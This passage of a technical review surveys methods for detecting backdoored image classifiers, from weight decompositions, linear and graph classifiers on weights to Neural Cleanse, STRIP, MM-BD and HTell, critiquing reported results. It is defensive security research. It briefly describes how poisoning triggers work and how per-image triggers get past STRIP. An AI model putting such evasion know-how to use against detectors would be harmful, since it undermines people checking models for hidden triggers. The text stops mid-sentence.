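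On MNIST, the lead over K-Arm is three networks out of 50, which could easily be chance. On TrojAI, it is ten out of 100, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference assuming the two results are independent, so the lead is probably real for this collection.

### How a buyer would use it

Each row of a decomposition's output has 2,000 numbers. Hossain and Oates call each row one feature and count 12 features for an MNIST network and 46 for a TrojAI network. But a random forest needs single numbers as inputs. They may have used all the entries, which would make 24,000 inputs for an MNIST network and 92,000 for a TrojAI network, or they may have reduced each row to one number. They do not specify which in their studies, so nobody can rebuild the detector exactly.

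If the random forest was trained on the entries directly, their signs are a further problem. IVA leaves the sign of every source arbitrary in each network, so two nearly identical networks could produce the same source with opposite signs, and a decision tree would treat them as very different. PARAFAC2 also gives a more compact description of each network, the four strengths in $c^{[k]}$, but the random forest receives the patterns $S^{[k]}$ instead.

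A joint fit also offers no obvious way to test a new network, because IVA estimates demixing matrices only for the networks in the fit. A buyer could repeat the fit with her network included, but this would also change the sources of all the reference networks, so she would have to retrain the random forest. Or she could keep the old results fixed and estimate a demixing matrix for the new network alone, but this would no longer be a joint fit.

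Hossain and Oates describe neither option. Their algorithm decomposes all $K$ networks and then classifies them, which suggests that the decomposition included the test networks, without their labels. If so, the reported AUCs are for a set of networks that the defender has from the start, and a single new network might be harder to classify. Roald and colleagues mention tensor methods that update their results as new data arrive, but stress that these methods rely on different assumptions from PARAFAC2.

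### Decomposing activations instead

*TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) uses IVA and PARAFAC2 in an input-based detector. The detector runs each network on example images of every class and records the activations (computed values) of the final layer only, because including the hidden layers gave worse results. Random projection brings the activations of all networks to a common size, and IVA or PARAFAC2 then decomposes them together.

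This detector takes the source that correlates most strongly across networks and compares the new network with known backdoored ones. It flags the network if at least one correlation is statistically significant, without using a random forest. Hossain and Oates reason that backdoored networks produce similar activations. They don't specify whether the example images carry triggers, which would matter greatly to a buyer who doesn't know the trigger.

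Among 38 ResNet50 networks from the TrojAI test set, the IVA version found 19 of the 22 backdoored ones and flagged three of the 16 clean ones. PARAFAC2 did better overall, with these AUCs:

| Collection | AUC |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.88 |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| TrojAI, Inception-v3 | 0.83 to 0.86 |

The ranges cover both hidden test sets of the June 2020 round, but the weight-based study used only one of them. On MNIST and TrojAI, the weights gave higher AUCs than the activations. The weight-based version also had a trained classifier, while the activation-based one used a fixed rule, so the higher AUCs don't show that weights hold more information about the backdoor.

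TEN-GUARD also casts some doubt on the figures for the rival detectors. It describes the MNIST collection just as the weight-based study does, with the same accuracies and attack success rate, but reports an AUC of 0.83 for Neural Cleanse instead of 0.78. Four of the rivals' running times agree to the second, but K-Arm takes 1,463 seconds instead of 541. On the same 100 TrojAI test networks, Neural Cleanse takes 2,117 seconds in TEN-GUARD and 5,234 in the weight-based study, while K-Arm takes 2,157 and 1,342. A faster computer would have shortened both detectors' times, so either their settings differed between the studies or some of the numbers are wrong.

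The TrojAI networks are public, so an independent team could settle much of this by rerunning the method, but nobody seems to have published a replication. The weight-analysis approaches that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI programme's final report include a much simpler one, a linear classifier trained on the weights themselves.

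## Can a classifier trained on raw weights recognise a backdoored network?

A classifier can be trained to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones directly from their weights, without first reducing the weights to norms, histograms or shared sources. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests the simplest version of this idea, a linear classifier that multiplies each weight by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Huster and colleagues treat each network as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and look for a flat boundary between the clean networks and the backdoored ones.

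### One coefficient for each weight

The method handles each architecture separately, because the 5,000th weight must be in the same position in every network. It leaves out any tensor whose size differs between networks, such as the last layer when the networks have different numbers of classes. Without the last layer, the detector cannot use the row means that Fields and colleagues studied, so any success must come from the earlier layers.

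Let $\tau_i$ be the list of all the remaining weights of network $i$, written out in a fixed order. The detector computes the probability of a backdoor as

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \cdot \tau_i + c)}} ,$$

where $\beta$ contains one coefficient per weight and $c$ is a constant. A sum $\beta \cdot \tau_i + c$ of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Logistic regression chooses $\beta$ and $c$ to minimise the average cross-entropy over the $N$ networks in the reference collection,

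$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i) \,\big] ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one.

A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, while the Trojan Detection Challenge published only 250 labelled networks for each image dataset. With so many more weights than networks, logistic regression can almost always separate the training networks perfectly, even if their labels are random. The method must therefore be judged by its results on other networks, because perfect separation of the training networks is no evidence that it works.

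To limit this problem, the method uses regularised regression, which discourages large coefficients. Huster and colleagues tune only the strength of the regularisation. For TrojAI, they hold back a random tenth of the training networks 30 times, choose the strength that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those held-back networks, and then train on the full set.

### Keeping 1,000 weights

Before this regression, the method discards most of the weights in two steps. It first trains a separate classifier on each tensor and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers have the highest average AUC on held-out networks. Without this step, a layer with a million weights could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64, even if those 64 were more informative.

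The second step scores each weight in the selected tensors on its own. If $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ is the AUC of a detector that uses only weight $k$, the score is

$$\sigma_k = \left| \mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5 \right| ,$$

and the method keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest scores. Suppose a weight has the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three backdoored networks and 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1 in three clean ones. The backdoored network has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 and the score is 0.39. An AUC of 0.11 would give the same score, because the regression can use a negative coefficient.

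This selection misses some informative weights. If a weight were near 0 in every clean network, and near 1 or −1 equally often in backdoored ones, it would distinguish the two groups perfectly. But its AUC would be 0.5, so the method would discard it. A linear classifier could not have used it anyway, because its score can only rise or only fall as a weight increases.

Some weights also score highly by chance. Among a million weights unrelated to the backdoor, measured across 96 networks of which half are backdoored, about 1,000 will have an AUC above 0.69 or below 0.31 by chance. If the test networks were also used to select the weights, a worthless detector would look accurate. Huster and colleagues do not state whether they repeated the selection each time they held networks back. However, some of their results were close to chance, which would be unlikely if the test networks had influenced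 the selection. Their results on TrojAI's hidden test networks do not have this problem, because NIST kept secret which of those networks were backdoored.

### Subtracting the starting network

In the later TrojAI rounds on images, NIST did not train networks from random weights. It started from a standard network already trained on a large image collection and trained it further on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. All networks of one architecture therefore had the same starting weights. The detector subtracts these from each network, tensor by tensor:

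$$T_j \leftarrow T_j - T_j^{\text{start}} .$$

This alone does not change how well a linear classifier can perform. It lowers weight $k$ by the same amount in every network, so the AUC of that weight stays the same, and the regression can absorb the shift in the constant $c$.

The subtraction has an effect when the method also normalises, dividing each tensor by the standard deviation of its own values. Suppose a tensor starts as (0.50, −0.30, 0.80), and fine-tuning turns it into (0.52, −0.30, 0.77) in one network and (0.54, −0.30, 0.74) in another. The changes are (0.02, 0, −0.03) and (0.04, 0, −0.06), so the second network's weights moved in the same direction but twice as far, perhaps because of a higher learning rate. If the method subtracts before normalising, both changes become (0.97, 0, −1.46). Normalising the fine-tuned tensors without subtracting would mostly remove the scale of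 the starting weights, which is the same for all the networks.

A buyer can use this step only if she knows which network the seller started from. For a popular architecture, she might guess that the starting network was one of the few widely downloaded versions.

### Hidden units in a different order

When each network starts from its own random weights, there is nothing to subtract, and a given position in the list no longer has a fixed meaning. Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

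$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) .$$

The weights into the two hidden units are (3, −1), and the weights out of them are (2, 5). Swapping the units changes these lists to (−1, 3) and (5, 2), but the network still computes the same function, with an output of 6 for $x = 1$ and 5 for $x = -1$. Permutation symmetry means that hidden units can be reordered in this way without changing the function. In the digit classifier, the 512 units that produce the feature vector can be arranged in more than $10^{1166}$ orders without changing any of its answers.

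Training from random weights is equally likely to produce any order. In a collection of such two-unit networks, each position would contain 3 about half the time and −1 the other half. A linear classifier with a coefficient for each position would give different scores to networks that behave identically. It could still detect a change that affects the whole tensor. For example, if a backdoor raised both incoming weights by 1, the average in each position would rise by 1 whatever the order.

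Huster and colleagues solve the problem by sorting the values in each tensor. Both versions of the small network then have the lists (−1, 3) and (2, 5). Position is meaningful again because each position corresponds to a quantile. In the largest layer of the digit classifier, which has 262,144 weights, about 10% of the weights fall below the value at position 26,214. The detector therefore compares the distributions of the weights, tensor by tensor and at very fine resolution.

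Sorting keeps every value but destroys the connections between them. The network

$$g(x) = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

has the incoming weights (3, −1) and the outgoing weights (5, 2), so its sorted lists are the same as those of $f$. But $g$ returns 15 for $x = 1$ and 2 for $x = -1$, so it is a different network. Sorting also mixes up the cells within each filter. A filter that detects vertical edges becomes indistinguishable from one with the same weights scattered at random.

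This loss is unnecessary for networks fine-tuned from the same initial weights. Their hidden units probably keep much of their original role, so filter 17 of one network remains comparable to filter 17 of another.

### Results on image classifiers

Huster and colleagues tested both versions on four groups of networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, all trained from random starts, and on three groups from Round 11 of TrojAI, all fine-tuned. The table gives the AUCs:

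| Networks | Start | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer convolutional network, MNIST | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, Round 11 | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, Round 11 | shared | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, Round 11 | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

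The results mostly fit the argument about order. Sorting helped three of the four groups with random starts and hurt all three groups with a shared start.

The CIFAR-100 networks are the exception, since the unsorted detector already separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly. The two groups must differ in some way that does not depend on the order of the units, but that difference need not be the trigger. The organisers made their backdoored networks by training clean ones further. Unless the clean networks in the collection had the same amount of extra training, a detector could score well by recognising that training. The paper does not examine this possibility.

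The method generally needed about 50 training networks to work well on the challenge's networks, although fewer were enough for some groups. A buyer who knows the architecture and has access to the dataset could train that many small networks herself. She would also have to choose which attacks to use on the backdoored ones.

For Round 11, there are also results from NIST's own test on 216 hidden networks. Huster and colleagues entered several versions of their detector, here with its results on Round 13, a round on object detectors:

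| Detector | Round 11 AUC | Round 11 cross-entropy | Round 13 AUC | Round 13 cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, unsorted | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| Full method, sorted | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Sorted, normalised over the whole network | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Unsorted, all tensors kept | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Unsorted, nothing subtracted | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
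| Sorted, nothing subtracted | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Sorted, nothing subtracted or normalised | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Best rival | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

On Round 11, the full method beat the best rival by 0.03 in AUC, a modest lead for 216 networks. Its advantage in cross-entropy was larger, so its probabilities were also much better calibrated. The rivals tailored their detectors to the round, while the linear method was the same in every round. The figures include vision transformers, but the unsorted MobileNet and ResNet results in the first table show that the method also worked on convolutional networks.

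The extra steps give small but consistent gains. Leaving out the subtraction more than doubled the cross-entropy of the unsorted version. Even the simplest version, which only sorts and selects, had an AUC of 0.93, while the detector based on coarse histograms reached 0.68 on the same round. Like a histogram, a sorted tensor describes the weight distribution, so the sorted version probably does better because it has finer resolution and keeps each tensor separate.

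### Two results for the sorted detector that do not fit together

The two tables contradict each other. On the hidden test networks, the sorted detector has an AUC of 0.99, but in the breakdown by architecture it has only 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81.

Combining the architectures cannot explain the difference. If the three architectures are equally common among clean and backdoored networks, a third of the pairs that the AUC compares consist of two networks with the same architecture. The average AUC on those pairs is 0.85. Even if the detector ordered every mixed pair correctly, the overall AUC would be

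$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = 0.95 .$$

The two results must therefore come from different networks or from differently tuned detectors. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, with about 96 networks per architecture, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and two architectures have low AUCs.

The breakdown was probably made by holding back some of the 288 published networks for testing, since the answers for the hidden ones were secret. But training on nine tenths of the published networks instead of all of them should not worsen the results this much if about 50 are usually enough. The restraint on the coefficients might matter more. Huster and colleagues tuned it for the hidden test but fixed it in advance for the Trojan Detection Challenge, and they may have used the fixed value for the whole breakdown. Neither their paper nor the programme's final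 report, where Reese and colleagues reprint both tables, gives a reason.

The unsorted results do not have this problem. They average 0.98 in the breakdown, which is consistent with the 0.99 on the hidden networks. A buyer of a fine-tuned network has better evidence for the unsorted version.

### Unfamiliar triggers and unfamiliar networks

A classifier trained on examples may recognise only the attacks in those examples. To test this, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Half were five-layer convolutional networks and half were three-layer fully connected networks. The trigger was either a checkerboard or a faint watermark, and both attacks succeeded 100% of the time without reducing accuracy on clean images.

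When the detector trained on both triggers, the sorted version needed only 20 networks to exceed an AUC of 0.95. The researchers then trained it on one trigger and tested it on the other, with half of the clean networks in each part:

| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |
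| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |

So the two triggers changed the distribution of the weights in similar ways, at least in the convolutional networks. This is more encouraging than the results of Hossain and Oates's joint decompositions, which lost much of their accuracy between collections. But two triggers are a small sample, and the test kept the dataset, architecture and training procedure the same.

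Round 13 of TrojAI was a harder test. The networks were object detectors, and the hidden ones differed from the published ones in their triggers and in other respects. All seven versions of the linear detector had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The full unsorted method, the best on Round 11, had a cross-entropy of 1.14, well above the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every network a probability of one half, so it often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. A trigger-reconstruction method reached an AUC of 0.93 and was the only method in the round above 0.8.

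The linear method had an AUC of 0.96 in an earlier object detection round, so the task itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Huster and colleagues blame the difference between the published and hidden networks. The size of the collection may also have contributed. The round had 121 published networks, about 40 for each of three architectures, which is fewer than the method usually needs.

The weights of these networks did contain some usable information, since the weight-statistics detector that took over 34 hours had an AUC of 0.75 on this round. Its features, such as norms and skewness, summarise whole tensors or channels, and may generalise to a new trigger better than 1,000 individual weights do. Huster and colleagues also suspect that a backdoor is harder to detect in a network with spare capacity.

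### Building the symmetry into the detector

Sorting ignores more than the order of the hidden units. Take the two matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both matrices contain two ones and two zeros, so sorting their entries makes them identical. But reordering the rows and columns cannot turn $A$ into $B$, because the two ones share a row in $A$ but not in $B$. A better detector would give the same answer for every order of the units and still distinguish $A$ from $B$.

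Another team in the TrojAI programme worked out how to build such detectors. Reese and colleagues explain the approach first for a plain list of three numbers. A general formula with constant, linear and quadratic terms has $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$ coefficients. If the result must stay the same for every order of the inputs, all three linear coefficients have to be equal. The nine quadratic coefficients reduce to two, one for squares and one for products of different inputs. This leaves four coefficients. If $S_1$ is the sum of the inputs and $S_2$ the sum of their squares, the products of different inputs add up to $S_1^2 - S_2$, and the formula becomes

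$$y = a + b\,S_1 + c\,S_2 + d\,(S_1^2 - S_2) .$$

Such a formula uses only the two sums, so it depends only on the mean and variance of the list. Higher-order terms also depend on other properties of the distribution.

A weight matrix $X$ needs operations that respect the order of both rows and columns. One of them is

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_l X_{ik}\, X_{lk}\, X_{lj} ,$$

or $XX^\top X$ in matrix notation. If the units of $X$ change places, the entries of $Y$ change places in the same way, so the sum of all the entries of $Y$ does not change. For $A$ this sum is 4 and for $B$ it is 2, so it separates two matrices that sorting confuses. The operation is closely related to the singular values, because it cubes each of them and leaves the patterns $u_i$ and $v_i$ as they were. The team alternated such operations with ordinary trainable layers, so that training could find its own features.

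When the method uses raw weights, ten layers with 1,000 × 1,000 weights each need more memory than a 24 GB graphics card has. The team therefore tried raw weights only on small networks that detect malware in PDF files, and had to use histograms for image classifiers. On the malware networks, raw weights gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for histograms.

On Round 11, these histograms gave an AUC of 0.68, far below the linear classifier's. The team reached 0.90 only by using gradients, which require images with triggers. Its detectors also ignored the order of the layers, so the comparison does not show that respecting the symmetry of the hidden units hurts detection.

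### Reading the network as a graph

The operations above process each matrix separately, so they still cannot distinguish $f$ from $g$. These two networks have the same incoming and outgoing weights and differ only in which incoming weights share a hidden unit with which outgoing weights. A graph can preserve this information by representing each unit as a node and each weight as an edge between two nodes.

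A graph neural network updates the numbers at each node by combining them with numbers from the neighbouring nodes and edges, then averages or sums the results over all nodes. It could, for example, multiply the incoming and outgoing weight at each hidden unit and add up the products. For $f$ this gives $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 5 = 1$, and for $g$ it gives $3 \times 5 - 1 \times 2 = 13$. Swapping the hidden units reorders the terms but doesn't change the sum.

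*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) applies a graph network to backdoor detection. It turns the classifier's last layer into a graph with the features on one side and the classes on the other. Each node starts with statistics of the weights attached to it, such as their mean, minimum and maximum. Some versions add a second graph made from the first convolutional layer. The two graphs are separate and leave out all the layers in between, so the detector does not use a graph's main advantage, the ability to follow connections from layer to layer.

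The researchers trained their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a small square as the trigger, and also used 752 networks from the first round of TrojAI. They trained the detector on 80% of each collection and tested it on the rest:

| Networks | Number | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trigger in a fixed corner | 800 | 98.38% |
| MNIST, trigger in a random place | 800 | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in a fixed corner | 300 | 99.67% |
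| CIFAR-10, trigger in a random place | 300 | 99.90% |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | 433 | 87.59% |
| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | 319 | 84.06% |
| TrojAI, both | 752 | 85.43% |

These results come from the best of several versions of the detector, chosen by their accuracy on the test networks, so they somewhat overstate its accuracy on new networks. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, the best version classified 99.67% of the test networks correctly but only 88.42% of the networks it was trained on. Detectors usually do better on their training networks, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

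Every MNIST attack turns zeros into nines, and every CIFAR-10 attack turns aeroplanes into trucks. A classifier with a coefficient for each weight could learn to check only the last layer's row for nine. This graph network cannot, because its input doesn't identify the classes, but it can still learn how this one kind of attack changes a last layer. It misclassifies one in seven of the more varied TrojAI networks.

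To test the effect of unit order, Vartak and colleagues swapped 1,000 random pairs of units just before the last layer in each MNIST network. The detector's accuracy was then 94.38%, compared with 98.13% for the best last-layer version without swaps. They take this as evidence that the detector works despite reordering. A detector that ignored order completely would give identical outputs before and after the swaps. However, the two figures come from versions that use different statistics at the nodes, which may account for the gap.

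The paper also claims that its graph network beats earlier methods on all its collections of networks. One of those methods is a weight-based method by Hossain and Oates, apparently the joint decompositions described earlier. In 2024, Hossain and Oates reported 96% accuracy for the decompositions on networks from the same TrojAI round, while the graph network's best accuracy on such networks is below 88%. The two studies used different selections of networks. If the decompositions did score lower than the graph network in this paper's comparison, their earlier result depended heavily on which networks were selected.

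### Detectors that read every layer

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) turns a whole ResNet18 into a graph with 10,125 nodes, most of them channels, and about 1.4 million edges. Each edge holds all the filter weights between two channels. A graph network passes information along one edge per round, so it needs many rounds to connect the first layer with the last. In the paper's experiments, training with more than three rounds exceeded the graphics card's 64 GB of memory.

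The detector first performs one round on the full graph. It then summarises the channels of each layer with statistics that don't depend on their order, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation. The resulting graph has 43 nodes and 50 edges, which is small enough for a graph transformer, a more powerful kind of network.

To test the detector, the researchers trained 200 backdoored ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks: a 3 × 3 patch (BadNets), the same patch blended faintly into the image, and an almost invisible warp of the whole image (WaNet). They chose the target class at random and varied the poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

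Each backdoored network has a clean twin with the same random seed, learning rate and other settings. Both twins are always in the same part of the data, either training or testing. This prevents the detector from recognising a test network by its resemblance to a training network with the same settings. The AUCs were:

| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
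| Graph network on the full graph | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Graph transformer on the full graph | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 |
| Two levels, graph network | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Two levels, graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The best version makes almost no errors. A small neural network that received only summary statistics of each layer had an AUC of at least 0.986 for every attack (first row of the table), so the distribution of the weights contains much of the signal, which agrees with the success of sorting. This result makes it hard to accept the suggestion by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues that a detector needs to relate distant parts of the network to find the traces of a backdoor, and that detectors limited to the full graph cannot do this easily. The graph network on the full graph flagged every network in the test for the blended attack, so it probably failed to learn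 anything useful about that attack.

At the threshold in use, the simple statistics missed 22.5% of the BadNets networks, while the two-level graph transformer missed almost none. The AUC does not reflect this practical weakness of the simple statistics.

These results come from one architecture and one dataset, and the detector was trained on examples of each attack. The high poisoning rates also make the classes unequal. If the altered images come evenly from all ten classes, a poisoning rate of 5% raises the target class from 10% of the training images to 14.5%, and a rate of 50% raises it to 55%. The clean twins had ten equal classes, so the detector could have learned to recognise unequal classes instead of triggers. Fields and colleagues checked their row means for this effect by training clean networks on unequal classes, and the same check would be useful here.

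Recent work outside image classification also gives reasons not to rely on tests with familiar attacks. *Z-PEFT*, which examines small add-on modules for trained networks, reports that high accuracy on known attacks and datasets did not necessarily carry over to new ones. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model read the weights of tiny transformers, and its detection rate depended strongly on the kind of backdoor.

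## How do weight-based detectors compare with those that use inputs?

Most published backdoor detectors run the network on photographs, random noise or specially optimised images. They require more from the buyer than weight-based detectors do, because she must supply images or computing time, but some can show her the trigger. It is harder to establish whether they also find more backdoors, because most comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods.

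### Detectors that examine images

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned images in a training set. After a BadNets attack, the images labelled with the target class are either real members of the class or images from other classes that carry the trigger. The network gives both kinds the same label for different reasons, so their feature vectors should form two groups.

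The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a procedure in which the defender clusters the activations, removes or relabels the suspicious images, and retrains the network. A common choice of clustering algorithm is k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of groups so that each point lies closest to the average of its own group. Suppose six images have the label "speed limit" and the feature vectors (5, 0), (6, 1), (5, 1), (1, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 8). With two groups, k-means separates the first three from the last three. If the last three turn out to be stop signs with a yellow square, the defender has found the attack. But k-means will also split a clean class in two when set to find two groups, so the defender must still judge whether the split is suspicious, perhaps by looking at the images.

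The buyer of a finished network can't use this method, because she has no training set to cluster.

STRIP examines single images while the network is in use. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the defender overlays the incoming image with many others and compares the network's predictions for the mixtures. If an ordinary picture of a cat is mixed separately with ten other pictures, the mixtures should receive a variety of labels. If the picture contains a trigger, the network may assign all ten mixtures to the target class, because a strong trigger survives the mixing. STRIP therefore rejects images whose predictions vary too little.

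According to Wang, Xiang and colleagues, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image can get past STRIP, because STRIP relies on the trigger pattern being the same across images. STRIP also tests images rather than the network itself, so a month without alarms may only mean that nobody has used the trigger yet.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the best-known detector that probes the network before use. It relies on a backdoor providing a shortcut to the target class. For example, a patch of 16 pixels might be enough to send every image to the target class, while sending every image to another class should require a much larger change.

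Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest such change. It uses the patch formula from the first section, $g(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, and treats both the pattern $p$ and the mask $m$ as unknown. For a suspected target class $t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, F(g(x))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for class $t$, which is small when the classifier assigns the altered images to $t$. The second is the sum of all mask values, which for a solid patch equals the number of pixels it covers. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the classifier assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $t$. Mask values can lie between 0 and 1, so the search can use gradients.

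The method repeats this search for every class, because the buyer doesn't know the target. It then tests whether one class has an unusually small mask. The test first takes the median mask size and computes each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of class $k$, with mask size $a_k$, is

$$A_k = \frac{|a_k - \mathrm{median}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}} ,$$

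where the constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a seven-class network gives mask sizes of 16, 55, 60, 64, 68, 71 and 80. The median is 64, the distances from it are 48, 9, 4, 0, 4, 7 and 16, and the MAD is 7. The first class has an index of 48 / 10.4 = 4.6, so the method flags it. The last class has an index of 1.5, which is too low to flag, and the method would ignore it even with a higher index because its mask is large.

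Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image, and two were the TrojanNN face-recognition networks that Fields and colleagues later examined. Every backdoored network had a class with an index above 3, and no class in a clean network reached 2. But in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked.

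The cut-off of 2 is the same regardless of the number of classes. If a clean network's mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre in about 21% of networks with ten classes and 63% of those with 43. Real mask sizes may not be independent or normally distributed, but six clean networks are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

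The search is also slow, because its running time grows with the number of classes. For the network with 1,283 classes, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days for the larger TrojanNN networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues then stopped all the searches early, completed only the 100 most promising ones, and ran 100 random classes for comparison. This reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target.

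Larger triggers are harder to detect because the target's mask is no longer unusually small. On GTSRB, where images are 32 × 32 pixels, detection failed when the white square was larger than 14 × 14. The outlier test also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, each with its own trigger, although the searches still recovered the triggers. Detecting a trigger that works on only one source class requires a separate search for each pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless a divide-and-conquer scheme reduces it.

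### Stimulating units and optimising inputs

ABS runs a few clean images through the network, changes the activation of individual units, and looks for units that push different images towards the same class. It then reconstructs a trigger that activates the suspicious units. Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran it with one image per class.

Universal litmus patterns are a small set of artificial images used to test a network for backdoors. The designers optimise the images together with a simple classifier on a reference collection of clean and backdoored networks, so that the two kinds respond differently. To check a new network, the buyer feeds it the patterns and passes its outputs to the classifier. She needs no photographs, but somebody must first train many networks similar to hers.

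FreeEagle cuts the network roughly in half. For each class, it optimises an artificial input to the second half to maximise that class's score, and looks for a class whose score is an outlier. BARBIE also optimises inputs to the later layers, and computes a "relative competition score". It flags networks whose scores fall outside a range obtained from clean networks, but doesn't name a target class.

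MM-BD, the detector of Wang, Xiang and colleagues, searches for an image that a class wins by the largest possible margin. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, the maximum margin of class $c$ is

$$r_c = \max_x \Big[\, s_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} s_k(x) \Big] .$$

MM-BD starts from 30 random images and changes their pixels, within their allowed range, to increase the margin. It keeps the largest margin found for each class. The image that produces this margin does not have to look like a trigger, so MM-BD makes no assumption about whether the attacker used a patch, a faint pattern or a warp.

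The target class should have the largest margin because a trigger is much more uniform than an ordinary class. Photos of birds differ in species, pose and lighting, while the same trigger appears in every poisoned image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repetition, which raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of other classes.

They also give an argument for a linear classifier, whose scores are $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x$. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least $\tau$. The attacker adds a pattern $v$ to an image $x$ from class $s$ and relabels it $t$. The clean and poisoned versions then satisfy

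$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot (x+v) \ge \tau .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $x$ and leaves $(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The pattern has to overcome the original margin and then create a new one for the target, so by itself it favours the target over the source by at least $2\tau$. This argument doesn't limit the margins of the other classes, so another class could have a larger margin than the target.

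To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of this distribution below the largest margin and $K$ is the number of classes, the test computes

$$P = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

and flags the network if $P$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the distribution gives $P = 0.086$ and passes, while one above 99.9% gives 0.009 and fails. Unlike the Neural Cleanse cut-off, this test allows for the fact that the largest of many values will be high by chance.

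### Random vectors fed to the last layer

HTell, a detector by Yu, Yin and colleagues, falls between the two families. It feeds random feature vectors into the network's head, which is its last linear layer or, in some architectures, its last few fully connected layers. If training has enlarged the region that the head assigns to the target class, more of the random vectors should fall in that region.

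HTell first runs 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers to see what range of values the features take. If they are never negative, as after a ReLU, it draws each entry of its random vectors evenly between 0 and 1. If they have both signs, it uses a normal distribution with mean 0, wide enough to cover the range it observed. (SqueezeNet, whose head is a convolution, needs the normal distribution although its features are non-negative.)

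The head then turns each of the $N$ random vectors into class probabilities. If $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for vector $n$, the two statistics are

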